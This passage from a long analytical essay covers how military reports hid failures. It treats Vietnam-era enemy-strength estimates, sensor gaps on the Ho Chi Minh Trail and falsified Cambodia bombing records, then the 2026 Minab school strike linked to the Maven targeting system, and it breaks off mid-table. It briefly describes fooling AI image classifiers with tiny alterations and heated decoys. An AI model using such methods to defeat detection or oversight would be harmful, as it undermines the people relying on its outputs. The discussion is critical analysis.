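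The enemy can respond by putting heaters in the decoys. If half the decoys set off the heat sensor, the pair of sensors responds to 225 decoys, and only about 26 percent of its detections are real targets. The Czech company Inflatech already sells inflatable copies of weapons that imitate the heat and radar signatures of the real ones as well as their appearance.

Requiring two sensors to agree also makes trucks easier to hide. If the enemy shields his engines so that the heat sensor detects only half the trucks, the pair will find 45 of the 100 trucks instead of 81. Commanders could strike when either sensor responds, but that would make decoys more effective again. The best rule depends on whether the enemy is mainly hiding trucks or building false ones, and he can switch between the two.

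AI can help with these checks, and developers can make a model harder to deceive by training it on altered images. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this with small digital photographs. An ordinary model classified 95 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, but less than 4 percent when the researchers made tiny changes designed to fool it. Training a model on such changes raised its accuracy on altered pictures to 46 percent, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered ones to 87 percent.

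There is less public evidence about how well AI detects physical decoys in war. Software that compares images over several days could plausibly flag a launcher that never moves, leaves no tracks and has no crew or supply trucks nearby. The enemy could move the decoy at night and send vehicles to it, but that would take fuel and soldiers' time.

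## How reports hid failure from commanders in Vietnam

The North Vietnamese worked hard to hide their roads and trucks from American airmen, but American reports also hid some failures. In 1967 intelligence officers lowered their estimate of the enemy's strength by leaving out whole groups. Before the March 1972 offensive, analysts estimated traffic down the Ho Chi Minh Trail using only the roads they knew about. In 1969 and 1970 officers recorded air strikes in Cambodia as strikes in South Vietnam.

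### Redefining the enemy

An order of battle is an estimate of an enemy's units and their numbers. In its May 1967 order of battle, the American military command in Saigon estimated enemy strength in South Vietnam at 292,000 people, including regular soldiers, guerrillas, political organisers and irregulars such as part-time militia who defended their own hamlets.

CIA analysts thought the command's estimate of enemy strength was much too low, mainly because it counted too few irregulars. The command counted 100,000 to 120,000, using estimates from South Vietnamese province chiefs. Captured documents suggested to the CIA that the number had reached 250,000 to 300,000 by the end of 1966. In May 1967 the agency told the State Department that the enemy's total strength was probably around 500,000. Sam Adams, the analyst who had studied the question most closely, put it at 600,000. Ford's *CIA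 and the Vietnam Policymakers* describes the dispute from the agency's files. Ford had been a senior CIA analyst of Vietnam and mostly takes the analysts' side, though he also criticises the agency's leaders.

The command argued that the irregulars were hard to classify, that there was little good intelligence about them, and that they had no military importance. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, saw no case for including "low-grade part-time hamlet self-defense forces". He had a point, because a total that counts a hamlet guard the same as a North Vietnamese infantryman is hard to interpret. But the command could have listed the irregulars separately with a wide range, and it wanted no number for them at all.

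The command also had political reasons for leaving the irregulars out of its estimate of enemy strength. It had been predicting that it would soon reach the crossover point, and a sudden increase in the estimate would have undermined that prediction. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned Washington that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher figure. Komer said that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

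The two sides met three times that year, in Honolulu, at CIA headquarters and in Saigon. According to Blood, they seemed to be near agreement until the leadership of the command's intelligence staff changed. In September George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, reported from Saigon that the staff appeared to be under orders not to go above 300,000. A few days later Carver gave way and accepted an estimate that gave no number for most of the irregulars. Participants disagree about whether the director, Richard Helms, ordered him to. Helms wanted an agreed figure, and he was already arguing with the military over the effects of the bombing.

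The resulting national intelligence estimate, issued on 13 November, gave the enemy 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | US intelligence agencies jointly | 285,000–305,000 |
| December 1966 | Sam Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | Military command | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA | about 500,000, perhaps more |
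| November 1967 | US intelligence agencies jointly | 188,000–208,000, leaving out political organisers and most irregulars |
| May 1968 | Military command and its allies in the dispute | 280,000–330,000 |
| May 1968 | CIA | 450,000–600,000 |

A reader who compared the two joint estimates would have thought that the enemy had lost about 100,000 men in sixteen months. A change in who is counted can produce a drop like this even when the enemy is growing. Suppose an enemy has 180,000 soldiers and guerrillas and 120,000 militia, and a year later it has 10,000 more soldiers and guerrillas and the same number of militia. If the first report includes the militia and the second leaves them out, the total falls from 300,000 to 190,000. For a fair comparison, an analyst would have to subtract the militia from the first total too.

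The November estimate explained deep in the text that its categories had changed and that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger, but the lower numbers were in the conclusions at the front. The command then announced that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000, and Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy's forces were steadily declining. A CIA-published review of Adams's story concludes that the estimate had "defined away" the issue.

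### What the Tet offensive settled

On 30 January 1968, at the start of the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacking towns and bases across South Vietnam. Within two days they had struck 39 of the 44 provincial capitals and fought their way into the grounds of the American embassy in Saigon.

The offensive badly weakened the argument that irregulars had no military importance, because the CIA soon found evidence that many of them had taken part. It also showed that the command's own figures conflicted. The command estimated that 77,000 people had attacked and that 38,600 of them had died. A CIA officer pointed out that if 1.5 men were wounded for each one killed, the dead and wounded would total 96,500, more than the number who had attacked.

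False reports of enemy dead could explain part of this, but so could the new definition. If an army leaves militiamen out of its estimate of enemy strength but counts them among the dead, it will overestimate how fast it is destroying the enemy's main forces. In March General William DePuy told a group of President Johnson's advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, compared the claimed losses with the official estimate of enemy strength and asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?"

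But Tet did not show what the correct total was. An attacking force of 77,000 could have come from an enemy force of 208,000 or 500,000. Carver later argued that the enemy's failure to keep up the offensive showed that the lower figures had been about right, but heavy losses could also explain that failure. In May 1968 Helms told the White House that the CIA and the military still could not agree. Ford treats the offensive as a vindication of the CIA's analysts, and it does vindicate their view that irregulars mattered, but it is weaker evidence for any particular number.

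Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS over a documentary about the dispute, and the trial of 1984–85 led to the release of a huge amount of information, according to the historian Edwin Moïse. Two of the command's former intelligence officers testified that they had known the true number was almost certainly much higher than 300,000. Their testimony is strong evidence that the ceiling was political, because they were admitting to a failure of their own staff.

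### Roads without sensors

Four years later, the Americans again underestimated what the enemy had, this time without changing a definition. On 30 March 1972, North Vietnamese divisions crossed the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams, and other columns attacked from bases along the borders with Laos and Cambodia. Some brought tanks that had come down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the sensors had not detected the tanks.

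General Lucius Clay, who then commanded the air force in the Pacific, asked how his analysts had missed so many tanks, trucks, guns and supplies. C. V. Sturdevant, an operations analyst on his staff, answered on 20 May. According to Nalty, Sturdevant blamed the assumption that the sensors covered the road network adequately, not the sensors themselves. They had covered "only a portion of the total available output system", meaning the known roads that vehicles could use. Much of the material had probably travelled at least part of the way on other roads, and the Americans also had poor coverage of rivers, bicycle paths and footpaths.

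Colonel Thomas Mathews, a former commander of Task Force Alpha, said that sensors covered the passes into southern Laos fairly well but could not cover all the exits, because the North Vietnamese had built so many roads. When a truck entered a section and did not promptly leave it, analysts assumed that it had unloaded or that aircraft had destroyed it. Trucks that left by an unmonitored exit could therefore be counted as destroyed, which made the bombing look more successful than it was.

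Suppose 100 trucks enter through a pass with sensors. Thirty unload or burn on the way, 20 leave by a road with sensors, and 50 leave by a road the analysts don't know about. The centre counts 100 trucks in and 20 out, so it reports that 20 percent got through, when in fact 70 percent did. If the enemy then builds another hidden exit, the reported figure will fall even though more trucks are getting through.

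From November 1971 through March 1972, the official estimates implied that an average of only 16 percent of the supplies entering Laos reached their destination. Nobody can now calculate the correct figure, but Sturdevant's explanation suggests that it was higher. Some traffic also went unrecorded. On 29 March, the day before the invasion, an aircraft that relayed sensor signals moved 18 miles west to avoid missiles and fighters, and mountains then blocked the signals from important sensors near one of the passes.

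Sheridan Moran, a colonel in air force intelligence, gave Congress a more favourable account. Representative Joseph Addabbo asked how the air force could justify more money for sensors when it had not known the enemy was coming. "We knew all the time what was coming down," Moran replied. The sensors had detected unusual traffic in southern Laos and just north of the border between the two Vietnams. But the number and size of the convoys had not shown that North Vietnam intended to invade with whole divisions instead of sending small groups of troops south for sudden attacks.

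Moran was defending a budget, and his claim to have known all the time is hard to reconcile with Clay's question. He was right that commanders could not infer a plan from a truck count, since the same convoy could be filling a depot for an invasion or replacing supplies used in small attacks. He and Sturdevant may each have been partly right, if the sensors detected that traffic had increased but missed much of it. The House Appropriations Committee was not persuaded and called the sensors' effectiveness against the invasion "questionable".

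The offensive did not surprise every commander. In October 1971 Leonard Sullivan, the Pentagon research official, had thought a surge down the trail unlikely, and the planners of that winter's bombing expected a season much like the last. But by the end of January 1972 Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland, was warning that Hanoi seemed willing to commit four of the five reserve divisions it kept in North Vietnam. He also had evidence that far more troops were moving south than a year earlier. He knew an attack was probably coming, but he could not learn from the sensors how much had already arrived to support it.

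### False targets in Cambodia

In March 1969, American B-52s began secretly bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, whose neutrality the United States officially recognised. The Pentagon later counted 3,630 sorties over fourteen months. The ordinary records listed these strikes as being in South Vietnam.

Major Hal Knight, who supervised radar crews that guided the bombers, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973 how bombing records were falsified. According to American Heritage, a courier from Abrams's headquarters brought Knight the real coordinates, which the pilots then received. After the flight, staff entered false information into the Pentagon's computers, and Knight burned the real records. He said he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions.

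The Senate Armed Services Committee's hearings, published as *Bombing in Cambodia* (1973), ran from 16 July to 9 August. They established that the records were false, but it was harder to establish who was responsible. *This Day In History* notes that Melvin Laird, the former secretary of defense, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, denied knowing about the falsification. The committee then released a November 1969 memorandum from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Time's *More Revelations on Bombing* reports that the memorandum showed Laird had approved false reporting to hide the raids, but did not settle what Kissinger had known.

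The false entries deceived members of Congress and officials who had access only to the ordinary records, but not Nixon and the commanders who ran the bombing, who had a separate channel for accurate reports. An analyst using the database to study whether bombing reduced enemy attacks in a South Vietnamese district might also have counted bombs that fell in Cambodia as having fallen in that district. Checking the entries for gaps or impossible values would not have revealed the error, because each one listed a plausible target and corresponded to a real flight.

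In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the Pentagon had arranged for its computers to turn true reports of strikes in Cambodia into false ones. He said officials believed the results partly because they came from a computer. He quoted Admiral Thomas Moorer, a later chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who regretted that the military had become "slaves to these damned computers".

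Weizenbaum seems to have got the mechanism wrong. By Knight's account, people falsified the data before it reached the computers, which only stored it. But this strengthens Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility, because Moorer's complaint blamed machines for something that officers had planned, approved and carried out. Investigators who looked only for a faulty program would have found nothing wrong.

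Just Tech's summary of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains the distinction behind this argument. Weizenbaum held that deciding is a kind of calculation that people can eventually program, while choosing depends on human judgement and can take account of things that can't be quantified. A computer could calculate where a bomber should release its bombs, but bombing a neutral country and lying about it were choices, and the people who made them remained responsible however many machines they used.

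Weizenbaum also objected that officers who did not understand their computers had used them to pick hamlets for bombing. Evidence from the Hamlet Evaluation System partly supports him, since its grades influenced the bombing but did not decide it alone.

### What each level of command left out

Most reports from Vietnam were not forgeries. Many lost their warnings gradually as staff combined and shortened them for the next level of command.

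The command arrived at its figure for irregulars, 112,760, by adding up guesses from province chiefs. It was still using that figure in the autumn of 1967, after more than a year and a half without a change. The six digits made it look like a count, and a reader in Washington could not see how little anyone had done to check it. The totals for trucks destroyed had the same weakness.

Senior officials could change the tone of a report without changing any figures. In February 1963, analysts from several agencies drafted an estimate warning of "very great weaknesses" in South Vietnam's war effort. John McCone, the head of the CIA, thought it too pessimistic and told his staff to consult the senior policymakers whose policy the estimate was meant to help judge. The final version, in April, found that "Communist progress has been blunted". McCone later told President Kennedy that the estimate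 had "indicated we could win". By November, South Vietnam's president had been killed in a coup and American officials could see that the war was going badly.

In September 1967 Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only the positive developments in the war. Richard Helms, the CIA director, sent one with a note protesting that the list did not give a true picture of the war. According to CIA official George Allen, Rostow removed the note before giving the list to Johnson. Without the note, the list would have been misleading even if every item on it was correct.

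Pessimistic reports also stalled inside the CIA. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21* says one of Adams's papers on enemy strength disappeared at headquarters and turned up in a safe, labelled "Indefinite Hold". The agency circulated another to a limited group that included nobody from the military command or the National Security Council.

Reports had to be shortened, since a president cannot read every one from the field. Combining many reports can cancel out random errors, but these errors were not random, because staff had reason to remove bad news more often than good. Another level of review could therefore make the result less accurate. After Tet, the intelligence agencies reviewed their own performance and found that Washington had not shared Saigon's sense of urgency. Even that review left out Carver's written dismissal of a warning from the CIA's Saigon office.

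### Who knew at the time

Some of the officers who produced the low estimate of enemy strength did not believe it. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's order-of-battle section, told Allen in July 1967 that he personally accepted a figure of 500,000, but added, "our hands are tied; this is a command position". Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure in Saigon, later admitted to Allen that he had not believed it. Allen, a committed opponent of the estimate, is the source for both conversations, but Hawkins's testimony at the CBS trial supports his account.

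McNamara did not rely on the command either. In April 1967 he asked the CIA for regular assessments of enemy strength, although this was normally the military's job. A compiler of the Pentagon Papers recalled seeing McNamara's handwritten "I don't believe it" on military reports. The day after the November estimate came out, Helms told Johnson that he had considered not publishing it, so Johnson knew it was contentious. Officials further from the dispute, members of Congress and the public were the most likely to accept its numbers without question.

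The warning of the Tet offensive did reach the White House. Bob Layton, who led a small group of analysts at the CIA's Saigon office, sent three papers in November and December 1967 predicting a major nationwide attack. The second, dated 8 December, concluded that the coming campaign would probably determine the future direction of the war. Carver forwarded it to Rostow a week later, with a note that it did not represent the CIA's view and rested on questionable assumptions.

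Carver was doing more than protecting the military's figures, since most of the agency's Vietnam analysts in Washington also thought Layton was wrong. They expected Hanoi to continue a long war of attrition. The low estimate of enemy strength may have made his warning easier to dismiss, but they could not have learned from a correct total when or where the enemy would attack. After the war had gone badly, Johnson and Rostow cited Layton's December paper in print as evidence that they had seen the offensive coming.

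## How people review AI recommendations, and the Minab school strike

In Vietnam, a warning could drop out of a report as staff shortened it for each level of command. Modern targeting software can drop a warning in one step, when it combines several records into a single entry on a ranked list. The officer who approves or rejects that entry may never see the records behind it.

### What a ranked list leaves out

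The Maven Smart System outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces and protected places such as schools and hospitals in blue, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. An officer can read the map at a glance, but the colours depend on the data entered in its databases. If the databases still list a school as a naval building, the officer may see it outlined in yellow instead of blue, with no sign on the map of a mistake.

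A score can also hide the age of the evidence. Suppose analysts were 95 percent sure in 2014 that a building was military, and that 3 percent of such buildings pass into civilian use every year. The chance that the building is still military falls to about 92 percent after one year and about 66 percent after twelve. If the list still shows 95, the officer cannot tell this building from one that analysts checked last week.

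A system that merges sources can count the same fact more than once, as the hamlet formula could. Suppose a building is as likely to be military as not, and three independent sources, each right 80 percent of the time, all call it military. The chance that they are correct is about 98 percent. If two of the sources had instead copied the third, the chance would be only 80 percent. An officer who sees "three sources" needs to know whether they are independent.

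The reviewer can make up for some of this by looking at a recent photograph, asking when someone last checked the record, or searching for the address online. But at 20 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets takes 333 hours, a full eight-hour shift for about 42 analysts. Software that compiles the list in minutes does not shorten this work unless it also does some of the checking.

### Experiments on trust in machines

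Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, takes two forms. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or they may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Linda Skitka and colleagues showed the second form in 1999, when they had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. All the students had the same working instruments, but some also had a computer that was supposed to announce important events. Those students noticed 59 percent of the events the computer failed to announce, while students without the computer noticed 97 percent.

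In the best-known study on a military question, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with more experience. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. However, the participants were members of the public, and an officer who has worked with one system for years may behave differently.

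Colin Holbrook and colleagues also published a study in 2024, using a more direct targeting task. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified one of them, and decided whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot with no information about the images then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. They were not soldiers, and the images were deliberately hard to remember, so they had good reason to doubt themselves.

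Even trained professionals sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In a 2025 study, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors whose language-model advice contained deliberate errors in some cases scored 73.3 percent on diagnosis, while those whose advice had no deliberate errors scored 84.9 percent. The same year, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon correct estimates at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

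People also trust machines too little. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only slightly more than the 74 percent scored by those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Both errors have killed people in war. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew accepted the classification and shot the jet down, killing both airmen. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack.

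A good reviewer therefore has to know when to disagree. Suppose software nominates 100 targets and 10 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 20, including 8 of the wrong ones, so 2 of the 80 approved targets are wrong. A careless reviewer rejects 20 at random and catches only 2 of the wrong ones, so 8 of the 80 are wrong. Both reject 20 percent of the targets, so a commander who used the rejection rate as evidence of human judgement would be relying on another proxy metric.

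### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

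Parents were hurrying to collect their children. One father told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that he was waiting at the door for his two sons when the first explosion threw him backwards. Both boys died. A local media organisation with government ties was present when he spoke, but other evidence supports the broad account. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door that day, and the United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawks.

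Reports of the death toll differ, even among those that cite Iranian officials. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the authorities' early figure. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives a breakdown from Minab's prosecutor, and Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives a larger total from state media. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN fact-finding mission's count.

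| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | at least 175 | not specified | The Washington Post |
| Iranian state media, in a later report | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | at least 110 | Amnesty International |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |

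The highest total may come from a misunderstanding. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the state media's figure of 168 as the number of people killed, most of them children, whereas Cohen gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. The early figure of 110 children was probably an error, because the same announcement listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which add up to the prosecutor's figure of 120. The UN mission's count is not final, but it is the best available because its investigators worked for neither government.

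### A record ten years out of date

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the mistake in September 2026, citing people involved in an unpublished internal Pentagon review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and some staff at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, trusted the recommendations too much.

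The building had visibly changed long before the strike. The Washington Post examined satellite images showing that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015, and that the building had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The New York Times found that the nearby watchtowers were gone and the walls were painted blue and pink.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the review, reports that the note went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. For almost seven years, one part of the American government had information that another part needed.

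The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the database of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. The Washington Post's source thought either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff had been responsible for the school's entry, but did not know which. The entry may also have had a low priority. Officials told The New York Times that the DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

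Once a building is in the database, analysts may not review it again until commanders consider a strike, according to a former senior defence official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. With thousands of entries, this is a reasonable way to save work in peacetime, but it leaves the checking until just before a war, when staff have the least time and the most targets. The Washington Post reports that planners added hundreds more locations in the last weeks before the attack.

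Human reviewers should still have caught the error at that stage. When a record is old, officers are expected to update it with recent satellite images. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders say that reviewers would normally look over each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anything looked odd, they could request a comparison of new and old images by computer-vision software. This procedure is weak because the software is used only after a person becomes suspicious. A reviewer who saw only a building next to a naval base, in a record that labeled it as naval, had little reason to request the comparison.

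The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, but they did not assess the school. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The specialists might have looked for civilian uses of the building instead of confirming its military use. The search could have been short, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

### Two accounts of the warnings

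*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) summarises a harsher account that CNN's sources gave in July. Three people told CNN that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

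If warnings were already on the screen, it is hard to explain the September reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The warnings may have covered whole groups of old records, while staff expected a specific alert if something was wrong with a particular building. Or senior commanders may have seen the warnings while the staff who prepared the list did not. The published accounts do not show whether either explanation is right.

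Staff who took the lack of an alert as a sign that a record was sound were making the same mistake as Skitka's students, which would be automation bias. Commanders who saw a warning and overrode it were accepting a risk to get on with the war, rather than trusting a machine too much, and better warnings alone would not have stopped them.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. That may accurately describe what Palantir had agreed to supply. But if some users thought the software checked for such flaws and Palantir thought it did not, nobody was checking for them.

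### The dispute over AI's role

The first well-sourced reports mostly rejected early suspicions that AI, and especially Claude, was to blame for the strike. Albergotti's sources in March blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. Officials told The New York Times that they had examined whether AI was responsible and thought it unlikely. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part.

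Albergotti's argument has some support. According to The New Arab, a separate surveillance tool detected the changes at the school, but its findings never reached the database. The analyst had also noticed the change in 2019. The strike still went ahead, so detection was not enough without a way to correct the target record.

Kevin Baker, writing in the Guardian, blamed an organisation built around speed. In his view, the military had designed the whole process to move targets quickly from a list to a strike, and had removed much of the time in which someone might have objected, so it is a mistake to ask whether a person or a program made the error. This explains how so many people could each do an ordinary job and together destroy a school, but it is less useful for deciding which part to change, since a fast organisation can still check its old records before a war begins.

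Later reporting on Maven weakens the claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Bloomberg's sources said the school was among the recommended sites. The database already labeled the school as military, so the recommendation does not mean that Maven found the school and classified it itself. Maven appears to have passed the label on in a form that some staff trusted more than they should have.

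David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation. He is very likely right, because American procedure requires a person to approve each strike, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered this one. His view is also consistent with Bloomberg's account, since a person can make the final decision and still rely on a recommendation that nobody has checked.

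### Which failures needed AI

Most of the reported failures could have happened with paper files. The school had its own wall and entrances by 2016, a year before Project Maven began, so the record was out of date before the software existed.

| Reported failure | Could it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as military | Yes |
| The analyst's note of 2019 never reached the database | Yes |
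| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Yes |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Yes, though a faster supply of targets may have added to the pressure |
| Maven recommended the school | Staff working by hand from the same record could have chosen it too |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | No, except with some other automatic check |

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a close precedent. An American aircraft struck the embassy and killed three people after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

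Speed is the hardest factor to judge. Bloomberg reported that Maven reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. If that allowed commanders to strike more old targets on the first day than their staff could recheck, AI contributed to the deaths even though it did not create the error. But staff could also have spent the saved hours checking targets. A former official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. A Revolutionary Guard naval base was an obvious target for the first day, so planners without Maven might well have struck it just as early. To find out, investigators would have to compare Maven's logs with the older war plans and with records of which targets staff rechecked.

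### The UN mission and the unfinished investigation

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. According to AP, the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile or by blast from the base. This does not mean that the people who aimed the missiles knew the building was a school.

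The mission's legal argument depends on recklessness. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence", and that the United States had acted wilfully because it was reckless. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings, if true, would support this, since ignoring a known risk is more culpable than never learning of it. Reports disagree about the exact offence. AP and Anzalone quote the mission on launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes it on making a civilian object the target. The finding is not legally binding. The White House rejected it, and the State Department said it gave the mission's findings no credibility.

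The American investigation has moved slowly. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Within a week of the strike, according to Cohen, analysts had finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the imagery and other intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered that review. A US official said that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have.

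Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read it, while commanders were still attacking targets in Iran. As a possible motive, they pointed to the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 assessment of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, which had contradicted the president, and to the agency's director later losing his job. The motive is hard to verify because the sources are unnamed, but officials who had recently seen this happen had reason to avoid volunteering another unwelcome assessment.

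An outside general submitted a first version of the investigation's report in April. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress on 19 May that the strike "correlated" with an American attack, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

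### More AI checking

Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

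These changes address the right failure. Public information is especially useful because it comes from outside the military's own database, so it can contradict a wrong entry there. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, and unless a person does, the old label can remain there and reappear in another system or a later plan.

The new checks could also make reviewers less careful. Suppose a list contains 20 wrong targets, and reviewers working without software catch 60 percent of them, leaving 8. When software flags some of the errors, reviewers feel reassured and catch only 10 percent of those it misses. If the software finds 80 percent of the errors, it misses 4, and between 3 and 4 remain after review. If it finds only half, it misses 10, and 9 remain, which is worse than having no software. In this example, the software has to find more than about 56 percent of the errors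 to improve on reviewers working without it.

Central Command could measure this by putting known errors into practice lists and recording how many the software and the reviewers each catch. It would also have to decide what happens after an alert. If commanders can dismiss alerts to save time, the new warnings may be no more effective than those that, according to CNN, commanders bypassed in February.

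## Checks that exposed bad numbers, and their limits

Commanders in Vietnam could also disregard warnings about their figures. Many of the best warnings came from McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis, which popular accounts often blame for the body count metric. From early 1967, its analysts argued in the office's papers that the attrition strategy could not work, relying mostly on the military's own records.

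Alain Enthoven, an economist, ran the office until the end of the Johnson administration. In 1971 he and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked with him there, published *How Much Is Enough?*, a defence of their methods. *Too Little McNamara?*, Barrett's review of the book, reports their complaint that nobody had "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war". The Joint Chiefs dismissed the informal studies the office offered. Enthoven and Smith were defending their own record, but documents from the time support much of what they wrote.

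The largest set of these documents is *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975), which collects every article from the office's Southeast Asia Analysis Report. According to Thayer, its editor, the office published fifty issues in five years and sent about 350 copies of each to commanders, the White House, the State Department and the CIA. It also invited rebuttals and printed many of them, so readers can still see what the army thought was wrong with the analysis.

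### Who started the fighting

Deitchman argued in 1966 that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore choose how many men to lose. In May 1967 the analysts tested this on detailed accounts of 56 fights from the previous year, each involving at least a platoon (roughly 30 to 40 men). Two years later they repeated the test with 68 fights that army historians had described.

| How the fight began | 56 fights in 1966 | 68 fights, October 1966 to May 1968 | Enemy dead in the 68 fights |
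|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked a fixed American position | 17 | 22 | 1,922 |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving unit | 13 | 8 | 532 |
| Enemy attacked troops landing from helicopters | 7 | 2 | 137 |
| Americans ran into a concealed, prepared enemy | 7 | 14 | 572 |
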